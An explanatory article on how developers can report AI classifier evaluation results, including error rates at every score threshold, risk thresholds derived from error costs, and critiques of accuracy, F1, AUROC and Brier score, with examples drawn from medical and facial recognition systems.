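# Reporting AI evaluation results so different deployers can apply different risk thresholds

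## Why deployers need different thresholds from the same results

An AI evaluation tests an AI system on cases whose correct answers the tester already knows. Developers, the people who build or test the system, often sum up the result in one number, such as the percentage of cases the system got right. Deployers, the organisations and people who put the system to use, rely on that number to decide whether to adopt the system and how to set it up. But the same mistake can be more serious for some deployers than for others. A hospital may consider a missed cancer far worse than an unneeded scan, while a university may consider one false accusation of cheating worse than several undetected cheats. The same result can therefore be acceptable to the hospital but not to the university. Both can use the same evaluation only if the developer publishes enough detail for each to weigh the mistakes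 for itself.

### Scores and the four outcomes

Many systems that classify cases as positive or negative first give each case a score, which is higher when the case looks more likely to be positive. A case is positive if it has what the deployer is looking for, such as a tumour, fraud or a match between two faces. Someone picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores at or above it. A flag leads to some action, such as an operation or a blocked payment.

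A flagged case is a true positive if it is actually positive and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is negative. An unflagged case is a false negative, or miss, if it is actually positive and a true negative if it is negative. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags.

Neither rate depends on how common positive cases are, so a deployer also needs the prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive. At a false positive rate of 5%, if 100 cases in 1,000 are positive, there will be 45 false alarms. If only one case in 1,000 is positive, there will be about 50 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

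Lowering the score threshold flags more cases that should be flagged and more that should not. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tabulates this effect for the software that British police use to search the Police National Database for an unknown person's face. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people with a photograph among some 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people without one.

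| Score threshold | True positives per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False positives per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of rates that the system has at one score threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more of every 1,000 people who are in the database, but adds a false match in 2 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds only 3 more and adds 195 false matches. Most users would probably take the first step and refuse the last. For the steps in between, the choice depends on the consequences of a false match, which the table does not show. The scores alone cannot guide the choice either, because 0.90 is a degree of similarity between two images, not a 90%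 chance that they show the same person.

### From costs to a risk threshold

Suppose that a false positive costs a deployer C_FP, a false negative costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. A case comes in that has probability p of being positive. If the deployer flags it, the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the deployer leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

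(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the deployer should flag the case when p is greater than

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The risk threshold t is the probability at which the deployer is indifferent between acting and not acting. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves t unchanged. The deployer therefore does not have to express either cost in money. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

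A risk threshold is easiest to read as odds. A threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which means the deployer considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and will accept up to nine false alarms for each case found. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10%, even if he or she has never thought of it as a number.

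Correct decisions often have costs or benefits too. The formula still works if C_FP is how much worse it is to flag a negative case than to leave it alone, and C_FN is how much worse it is to leave a positive case alone than to flag it. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The formula gives a risk threshold of about 40% for a $10 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 payment, so the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment that has even a 4% chance of being fraudulent. The bank therefore needs a different threshold for each payment size, even though it uses a single system.

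If a system's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases given a score of 20% turn out to be positive, and likewise for other scores, the deployer can use t directly as the score threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state this as a theorem: given calibrated scores, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is the cost ratio itself. Similarity scores like those of the police software do not allow this shortcut. The deployer can still work out the average cost per case at each published operating point:

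FPR × (1 − prevalence) × C_FP + (1 − TPR) × prevalence × C_FN.

The first half is the loss from false alarms, and the second half is the loss from misses. A deployer does best at the operating point with the lowest total loss, unless flagging every case or flagging none would give a lower total.

### Two systems and three deployers

In a hypothetical example, two systems, A and B, classify the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. Both have a strict, a middle and a loose setting, with false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 20% respectively. At these settings, A finds 60%, 75% and 85% of the positive cases, while B finds 40%, 75% and 95%.

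Deployer X counts a false alarm and a miss as equally harmful, at 1 each, so its risk threshold is 50%. For deployer Y, a miss is as harmful as 20 false alarms, so its threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. For deployer Z, a false alarm is as harmful as ten misses, so its threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The table shows each deployer's total harm from errors for every option, counting the less harmful kind of error as 1.

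| Option | False alarms | Misses | Cost to X | Cost to Y | Cost to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 9 | 40 | **49** | 809 | 130 |
| A, middle | 45 | 25 | 70 | 545 | 475 |
| A, loose | 180 | 15 | 195 | 480 | 1,815 |
| B, strict | 9 | 60 | 69 | 1,209 | 150 |
| B, middle | 45 | 25 | 70 | 545 | 475 |
| B, loose | 180 | 5 | 185 | **280** | 1,805 |
| Flag everything | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |
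| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | **100** |

X should buy A and run it at its strict setting, for a cost of 49. Y should buy B and run it at its loose setting, for a cost of 280. A's best setting would cost Y 480, and flagging everything would cost 900. Z should buy neither, because even A's strict setting would cost Z 130, compared with 100 for going without.

These differences follow from the risk thresholds. At its strict setting, A flags 69 cases, of which 60, or 87%, are positive. That is below Z's threshold of 91%, so Z loses by acting on those flags. If Z thought a false alarm was as bad as six misses instead of ten, its threshold would drop to 86% and A would be slightly better than nothing, with a loss equivalent to 94 misses instead of 100. Moving B from its middle setting to its loose one flags another 155 cases, of which 20, or 13%, are positive. These extra flags are well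 worth having for Y, whose threshold is 4.8%, but mostly a waste of effort for X.

If the developer had published only one number, which system looked better would have depended on the metric. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. At their most accurate settings, both strict, A gets 95.1% right and B gets 93.1%, so A looks better on accuracy. Another common metric, AUROC, is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. With straight lines between the points, AUROC is 0.89 for A and 0.93 for B, so B looks better on that metric.

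Choosing by accuracy works for X, but Y would pay 480 at best when it could have paid 280, and 809 if it kept the setting at which A scored 95.1%. Choosing by AUROC works for Y, but X would pay 69 instead of 49. Both metrics make a purchase look attractive to Z, which should not buy at all. The columns of false alarms and misses would have been enough for all three to choose well, and the developer could have filled them in without knowing that X, Y or Z existed.

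### Why a developer cannot fill in the costs

Deployers vary widely. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, individuals, companies and public bodies all count as deployers if they use an AI system that is under their control, unless the use is personal and unrelated to work. A hospital and an insurer can deploy the same system. NIST, the US standards agency, does not prescribe a risk tolerance in its AI Risk Management Framework because it considers the acceptable level of risk "highly contextual and application and use-case specific".

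Even within one profession, people disagree about the right threshold for the same decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery by estimating the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is a risk threshold of 10%, but clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unneeded advanced operations for each needed one, and at 40%, up to 1.5. Patients also differ. In the prostate example of Vickers and colleagues, a man with school-age children may want any lethal cancer found early, while another who dislikes invasive procedures would agree to a biopsy only at a higher risk.

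The right threshold also depends on what the deployer does after a flag, which can change while the system stays the same. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking only if a person's risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If a better drug with the same side effect cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%, even though the model that predicts heart attacks has the same error rates as before.

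Washington State University closely resembles deployer Z. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) told instructors that the university had stopped using its AI-writing detector. It had run 148,547 student assessments through the detector in one term, and Davis calculates that even a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,485 wrong flags. (This is slightly too high, since it assumes humans wrote every assessment.) Davis also had other reasons, including that students could not see the detector's output. Turnitin's vice-president of AI told Times Higher Education, in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, that the company accepts missing some AI-written text and tests to keep false positives under 1%. Turnitin had therefore chosen one trade-off for all its customers, and its strict setting was still not strict enough for this university.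 The vice-president also said that a detection should start a conversation between teacher and student. If a teacher uses it only for that, a false alarm does much less harm than one that leads to a disciplinary hearing, and a looser setting might be better.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs raised the score threshold for national database searches after learning in September 2024 that the software was biased. The share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The drop doesn't show how many good leads the police lost, because potential matches include false ones.

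It is also not obvious whose costs should count. A missed lead harms the force's work, but much of the harm from a false match falls on the person wrongly matched. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positive rates of 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. Recital 13 in the EU AI Act's preamble notes that using a system may affect people other than the deployer. The formula for t uses whatever costs the deployer enters, so if a deployer enters only its own, the threshold will not account for harm to anyone else.

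The same force may even need two policies. Officers review the candidates from a database search before anyone acts on them. In live recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, an alert may send an officer straight to the person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) treats false alerts as generally worse for the person than missed identifications, and cites police guidance that false alerts should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments. In its test, raising the score threshold from 45 to 63 cut false alerts from 48 to none and lowered the true positive rate from 93.8% to 83.1%.

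A developer who cannot know the costs of errors can still calculate results for a range of costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for models that help decide whether a donated kidney stays in the normal order of offers or leaves it. It sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and reports the average cost of each policy for seven costs of a false negative, from 0.1 to 9. These correspond to risk thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

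## What a single headline score assumes about the costs of error

Accuracy favoured system A in the example above and AUROC favoured system B, because each metric suits some deployers' costs better than others'. Most common metrics are averages of the expected cost per case over different risk thresholds. The weight a metric gives each threshold shows which deployers it suits.

Averaging over deployers requires putting their costs on one scale. Suppose that each deployer's two costs add up to 2. A deployer with risk threshold t then loses 2t from a false positive and 2(1 − t) from a false negative. At t = 50% both errors cost 1, while at t = 10% a false alarm costs 0.2 and a miss costs 1.8. If the scores are probabilities and each deployer uses its own t as the score threshold, the earlier formula for the average cost per case becomes

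L(t) = 2t × (1 − prevalence) × FPR(t) + 2(1 − t) × prevalence × (1 − TPR(t)),

where FPR(t) and TPR(t) are the system's error rates at that score threshold.

| Metric | Formula in terms of L(t) | Risk thresholds that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a score threshold of 50% | 1 − L(0.5) | Only 50% |
| Brier score | ∫ L(t) dt, from 0 to 1 | All equally |
| Log loss | ∫ L(t) / (2t(1 − t)) dt, from 0 to 1 | Those near 0% and 100% |
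| AUROC of a calibrated system | 1 − (average of L(s) over the system's scores s) / (4 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)) | Those where the system's own scores are common |

Flores and colleagues combine these results but use costs of t and 1 − t, which are half as large, so their expected cost averages to half the Brier score. The theorem in their main text omits this factor of 2, but the proof in their appendix includes it. Two other popular metrics, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, are not in the table because no set of weights on L(t) produces them.

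### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy suits a deployer for whom false positives and false negatives are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, it equates a wrongful imprisonment with a wrongful release. High accuracy is also easy to get when positive cases are rare. If 1% of cases are positive, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate, while one that finds 80% of the positive cases and flags 5% of the negative ones is only about 95% accurate.

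Researchers often turn to F1 for this reason. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. In terms of the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 ignores true negatives, so a system gets no credit for leaving negative cases unflagged. F1 still implies a risk threshold, but that threshold depends on how well the system performs, even though the harm from a missed cancer doesn't depend on that. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more case, which has probability p of being positive, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. A developer who tunes a system for the highest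 F1 and reaches 0.8 has in effect used a risk threshold of 40%, at which a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who reaches only 0.2 has in effect used 10%, at which a miss is nine times as bad.

F1 also depends on which class the developer treats as positive. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Treating "benign" as the positive class gives 0.76 for the same decisions.

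### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a system's predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Lower is better. A single case shows how the score relates to the costs of error. If a positive case gets a probability of 0.7, every deployer with a risk threshold t above 0.7 doesn't flag it and loses 2(1 − t). Adding up these losses for all thresholds from 0.7 to 1 gives (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, which is the squared difference. If the case is negative, every deployer with a threshold up to 0.7 flags it and loses 2t, and these losses add up to 0.7² = 0.49, again the squared difference. *Technical Note* (2011) plots the expected cost for a whole test set against the threshold and proves that the area under this curve is the Brier score.

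The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, so half of the weight goes to deployers who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. The surgeons who use ADNEX have thresholds between 5% and 40%, so 65% of the weight in its Brier score goes to thresholds that none of them would use.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected to the Brier score on these grounds in 2017, using simulated tests that Flores and colleagues reproduce. One in five patients has the disease. A sensitive test finds 95% of them but also flags half of the healthy patients, while a specific test finds only half of the ill patients but flags just 5% of the healthy ones. The sensitive test has a Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the specific test's 0.14 and even worse than the 0.20 for flagging nobody. Yet a doctor with a risk threshold of 5% should prefer the sensitive test. Per 1,000 patients, its errors do as much harm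 as 590 false alarms, compared with 1,940 for the specific test and 3,800 for flagging nobody. The example is unfavorable to the Brier score because both tests give only a yes or a no, which count as probabilities of 100% and 0%. A common remedy is to average only over the thresholds that deployers might have.

The Brier score also depends on prevalence. A system that gives the prevalence as its probability for every case has a Brier score of 0.25 if half of the cases are positive and about 0.01 if 1% are. A low Brier score may therefore just mean that positive cases are rare.

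Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the system gave to the outcome that occurred. It weights each threshold t by 1/(2t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. Equal steps in the logarithm of the odds get equal weight, so the range from 1% to 10% counts about as much as the range from 50% to 92%. This suits tasks in which one kind of error may be far worse than the other. But a few overconfident answers can dominate the result, and one positive case with a stated probability of 0 makes the log loss of the whole test infinite.

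### AUROC and the problem of weights

AUROC and the Brier score average performance over thresholds, though they are often described as threshold-free because nobody has to choose a threshold to calculate them. An average needs weights, and choosing weights means assuming how common different costs are. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that if each deployer sets the threshold that is best for its costs, nobody chooses AUROC's weights, because they come from the scores of the system under test.

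Suppose two calibrated systems are tested on a task in which 20% of cases are positive. The cautious system assigns a probability of 10% to half of the cases and 30% to the other half. Its AUROC is 0.66, an average in which deployers with thresholds of 10% and 30% count equally. The bolder system assigns a probability of 5% to four fifths of the cases and 80% to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.88, an average that gives four fifths of the weight to deployers with a threshold of 5% and one fifth to those with a threshold of 80%. Comparing 0.66 with 0.88 therefore means comparing losses for two different groups of deployers. Hand likens this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on the people's heights. He argues that how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on the problem and cannot depend on the classifier.

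Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every system, which makes comparisons consistent. He recommends that researchers who have a view of the likely costs use their own weights and also report a standard version so that others can compare results. The standard weights peak at a threshold of 50% and fall to about a third of that peak at 10%. They therefore favour deployers for whom the two kinds of error have roughly equal costs, and a surgeon with a threshold of 10% has little reason to accept them.

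Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended AUROC against Hand. Their fuller answer came from Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, and it turns on how deployers set thresholds. A deployer who does not trust the scores as probabilities may use them only to rank the cases, and then flag a certain share from the top. Suppose that this share is 1 − t, so that a deployer flags more cases the worse it considers a miss. Averaged equally over all t, the expected cost is then

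2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUROC) + 1/3 − prevalence × (1 − prevalence).

Under this rule a higher AUROC always means a lower average cost, and the weights are the same for every system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the point with two kinds of model tested on the same data. The naive Bayes model has the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67), and the decision tree has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). Which one costs less depends on what deployers do with the scores:

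| How deployers set the threshold | Average cost, naive Bayes | Average cost, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses a score of 50% | 0.510 | **0.375** |
| Each uses its own risk threshold as the score threshold | 0.328 | **0.231** |
| Each flags a share 1 − t of the cases | **0.188** | 0.248 |

The model with the worse Brier score has the lowest cost in the table. The defence is therefore mathematically sound, and it shows that a good ranking can be valuable even when the probabilities are poor. But few deployers should follow the rule behind it when positive cases are rare. A deployer with a threshold of 10% would have to flag 90% of cases, even if only 1% were positive. At that prevalence, the formula gives an average cost of 0.32 per case for a system with a perfect AUROC of 1, whereas flagging nothing has an average cost of 0.01.

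### When a deployer can act on only some cases

AUROC is easier to justify when capacity is limited. Hand's objection applies only when each case is decided by comparing its own score with a threshold, as *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) explains. A hospital with a few free intensive-care beds decides differently, because whether one patient gets a bed depends on how ill the others are.

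Suppose a deployer acts on the K cases with the highest scores. With K fixed, finding one more positive case removes both a miss and a false alarm. The total cost is therefore a constant minus (C_FP + C_FN) × TP, and the best system is the one that finds the most positive cases in its top K, whatever the two costs are. Flores and colleagues show that, for the same reason, precision and recall at a fixed K always rank systems in the same order. This assumes that at least K cases are worth acting on.

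If K could be anything, AUROC is a reasonable summary. Hand himself notes that if every share of cases from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be the deployer's capacity, the average true positive rate is

prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUROC,

which is almost the same as AUROC when positive cases are rare. Most real capacities, however, are at the low end of that range.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, give an example of how much this matters. They had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and compared two of the resulting models, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. They imagined a team that sees a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive, and loses $10 on each false alarm and $100 on each miss. Reviewing nothing would cost this team $1,000,000 a month. The table compares each model with that baseline.

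| Cases reviewed per month | Positive cases found, AUROC 0.7471 | Saving, AUROC 0.7471 | Positive cases found, AUROC 0.7695 | Saving, AUROC 0.7695 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 603 | about $16,000 | 562 | about $12,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,287 | about −$58,000 | 1,351 | about −$51,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,462 | about −$619,000 | 3,714 | about −$591,000 |

With 5,000 reviews, the smallest of the three capacities, the model with the lower AUROC finds 41 more cases and saves more money. The other model does better at the two larger capacities, but both models lose more money there than reviewing nothing would, because the cost of the extra false alarms exceeds the value of the extra cases found. Only the smallest capacity is therefore worth using, and choosing by AUROC would mean using the worse model there. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call the figures illustrative because they chose and scored the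 models on the same data and assumed that only prevalence would change in use.

### AUROC and precision-recall area for rare events

Researchers also disagree about whether AUROC is misleading when positive cases are rare. Consider a system that finds 80% of positive cases and flags 5% of negative ones. If half of all cases are positive, 94% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are positive, 14% of its flags are correct. AUROC is the same in both situations because neither error rate depends on prevalence. Critics conclude that AUROC makes systems for rare events look better than they are. Many recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall over all score thresholds, and the area under it. Both precision and this area fall as positive cases become rarer. For a system that ranks cases at random, the area equals the prevalence, while the AUROC is always 0.5.

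Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call AUROC misleading, because it measures how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones, and independence from prevalence is an advantage for that purpose. Prevalence is a feature of the population, while the cost of an error depends on the decision, so a metric does not account for costs just because it changes with prevalence. They reject the area under the precision-recall curve because, like F1, it ignores true negatives, which in medicine are usually people spared an unnecessary treatment. They make an exception for tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where it is unclear what counts as a true negative.

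McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, also reject the claim that precision-recall area is generally better for rare events. They warn that it can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. The way the metric is calculated makes this plausible. Suppose a system ranks a negative case first and a positive case second. Swapping them raises the precision at that positive case from 1/2 to 1. Swapping a similar pair at ranks 100 and 101, with 50 positive cases above them, raises the precision at the pair's positive case only from 51/101 to 51/100, about a hundredth as much. AUROC rises by the same amount in both cases, since each swap puts one more pair in the right order. If cases from a high-prevalence group fill the top of the ranking, a developer gains most precision-recall area by improving the system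 for that group.

The defence of AUROC is convincing if developers use it only to describe ranking. The critics are right that a value of 0.95 does not show that a system for rare events is worth using, and Van Calster and colleagues agree that no AUROC is high enough to show this, whatever the prevalence. They add that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for the patients at highest risk.

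### Metrics that reward wrong probabilities

A metric is proper if, on average, no system can get a better value than one that states the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other system gets a worse value, as with the Brier score and log loss. AUROC is proper but not strictly so, because changing the probabilities without changing their ranking leaves it the same. Van Calster and colleagues call such metrics semi-proper. With an improper metric, a developer can improve the result by making the probabilities worse.

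Accuracy is improper at most thresholds a deployer would use. In the test on 894 women, ADNEX's probabilities were too low on average: 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities and recalculated the metrics. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, but at a threshold of 10%, accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. The correction pushed more women above 10%, so the model flagged about 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones, or about eight unneeded operations for each needed one. A surgeon using a 10% threshold accepts up to nine, so the corrected model is slightly better for that surgeon, even though it makes many more errors.

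They also ran a simulation with known true probabilities, in which about 30% of cases were positive and the threshold was again 10%. A system that gave the true probabilities was right 41% of the time. They then distorted the probabilities by cutting every one below 50% to a tenth of its value and pushing the others close to 100%. The distorted system was right 74% of the time, while flagging nobody would have been right 70% of the time. The distorted system looks accurate mainly because it misses most of the positive cases, and a 10% threshold implies that missing a positive case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

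Van Calster and colleagues sorted 32 metrics by whether they are proper and whether they have a clear focus. A metric with a clear focus either describes statistical performance alone or measures the value of decisions in a way that properly accounts for the costs of errors.

| Type of metric | Number | Meet both criteria | Those that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 3 | 1 (AUROC) | Precision-recall area and partial AUROC lack a clear focus |
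| Calibration | 6 | 6 | None |
| Overall closeness of probabilities to outcomes | 9 | 7, including Brier score and log loss | Two are improper |
| Classification at one threshold | 11 | 0 | All are improper, and F1 also lacks a clear focus |
| Value of decisions | 3 | 3, including net benefit and expected cost | None |

Seventeen metrics met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives the same totals. The true and false positive rates are among the 14 that met only one, because a developer can improve the first by flagging more cases and the second by flagging fewer. Both are still worth reporting because deployers need them to work out their own costs of error, and Van Calster and colleagues accept reporting the two side by side as a description.

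### What single numbers are still good for

Researchers mostly report the metrics that fit the fewest deployers. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability of algorithms) and CHIL (machine learning in health). At ICML and FAccT, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, and AUROC came second. At CHIL, AUROC was the most common. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a strictly proper metric such as the Brier score or log loss, and at ICML fewer than 5% did. The language model will have misread some papers, but probably not enough to change the overall pattern. Flores and colleagues argue that most deployers decide about each case separately and do not know their exact threshold in advance. The Brier score and log loss suit these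 conditions best.

A single number is enough to choose between two systems if one has a higher true positive rate than the other at every false positive rate. That system can serve every deployer at least as well, and it will have the higher AUROC. But this is rare. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier beat all the others in this way on only one of ten datasets. Deployers most need help choosing between similar systems, whose ROC curves are especially likely to cross.

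Single numbers are more useful to developers. A low AUROC shows that a system does not separate positive cases from negative ones well enough. Correcting its probabilities will not fix that, so the developer needs better data or a better model. The Brier score and log loss help developers choose between versions of a model on the same test set before anyone knows who will use it. A single number also makes it practical to compare hundreds of results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used AUROC to score repeated runs of their coding agents, and found that scores varied more between identical runs of one agent and model than between the averages of different combinations. But they advise against converting a difference in AUROC into money. A team should instead apply its own decision rule to held-back data and count the errors using its own prevalence and costs.

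## Publishing error rates at every threshold

If the developer publishes the system's error rates at every score threshold, a deployer can weigh the errors by how harmful they would be in its own setting. This takes little extra work, because once the developer has a score for each test case, it can calculate the error rates at any threshold without running the system again.

### Building the table

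The developer records each test case's score and correct answer, then sorts the cases by score. Starting above the highest score, the developer lowers the threshold one distinct score at a time and counts the positive and negative cases at or above each threshold. Suppose a test has four positive cases, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six negative cases, which score 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

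| Score threshold | True positives (of 4) | False positives (of 6) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The error rates change only when the threshold crosses a case's score, so a threshold of 0.65 flags the same cases as one of 0.7. A positive and a negative case both score 0.6, so no threshold can flag one without the other. The developer should also say whether a case that scores exactly at the threshold counts as flagged, as it does here.

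A table for a real system needs the same columns. The counts matter because a false positive rate of 0% means little if the test had six negative cases and a lot if it had 100,000. (Strict settings need especially many negative cases.)

The thresholds matter because different systems' scores have no common scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on NIST's tests, compares the scores that several algorithms gave to two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, a failed match, and a third company's algorithm gave 6803.72, another strong match. Even one company's scale can change with an update. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* reports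 that the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% went from 2,422,541 to 0.916 between two versions of Innovatrics' fingerprint search software.

The fullest disclosure is a file with the score and correct answer for every test case. Anyone can build the table from it. Van Calster and colleagues published such a file for the 894 women in their test of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. A file like this doesn't have to include the test material, so a developer can publish it and still keep the test cases secret for future use.

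### ROC, precision-recall and DET plots

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with one point for each row of the table. It runs from the bottom left, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The closer the curve comes to the top left corner, the better the system. Deployers with different shares of positive cases can use the same curve. But ROC plots usually leave out the score thresholds, so a deployer can see that a system can find 75% of positive cases at a false positive rate of 5% without knowing which threshold gives that result. The developer can solve this by labelling points on the curve or printing the table beside it.

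A precision-recall curve shows directly what share of flags are correct, which is useful to whoever has to check them. However, it is valid only for the prevalence in the test set. A deployer with a different prevalence first has to recover the false positive rate:

FPR = TPR × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision,

where prevalence is that of the test set. For example, if a system has a recall of 75% and a precision of 62.5% on a test set with 10% positive cases, its false positive rate is 0.75 × (0.1/0.9) × (0.375/0.625) = 5%. Without the test set's prevalence, the deployer cannot do this conversion.

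A detection error trade-off (DET) plot shows the share of positive cases that the system misses, which is 1 − TPR, against the false positive rate. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each tenfold change covers the same distance, which suits systems with very low error rates. A fingerprint matcher that NIST tested misses 0.19% of genuine matches at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.55% at a false positive rate of 0.01%. These two points are far apart on a DET plot, but on a ROC plot both would be within 1% of the top left corner and nearly impossible to tell apart. Grother gives the same reason for using logarithmic scales in face recognition, where the false positive rates that matter in practice are often far below 1%.

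Van Calster and colleagues say that showing ROC or precision-recall curves is not wrong, but that in their experience the plots add little beyond AUROC and a measure of the value of decisions. The criticism is fair for a curve without thresholds, especially in medicine, where models usually give probabilities and a doctor can apply a risk threshold directly. It applies less to a table with thresholds and counts, which a deployer needs to choose a setting when the system gives arbitrary scores.

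### Finding the best point on the curve

On a ROC plot, all points that cost a deployer the same lie on a straight line. If the false positive rate rises by a small amount d, the cost per case rises by d × (1 − prevalence) × C_FP. To make up for this, the true positive rate has to rise by enough to save the same amount on misses, and each unit of true positive rate saves prevalence × C_FN. The line therefore has a slope of

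((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (C_FP / C_FN).

Lines closer to the top left corner mean lower costs. To find the lowest-cost setting, a deployer can place a ruler at this slope in the top left corner of the plot and slide it towards the curve until it first touches. A steep line touches the curve near the bottom left, at a strict setting, and a shallow line touches it near the top right, at a loose one.

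A deployer can also do this without a plot by calculating TPR − slope × FPR for each option and choosing the one with the highest result, which is the height where the line through that option's point meets the left-hand axis. In the earlier example with systems A and B, 10% of cases are positive, so the first factor in the slope is 9. X considers a false alarm and a miss equally bad, so its slope is 9. Y considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so its slope is 9/20, or 0.45. Z considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, so its slope is 90.

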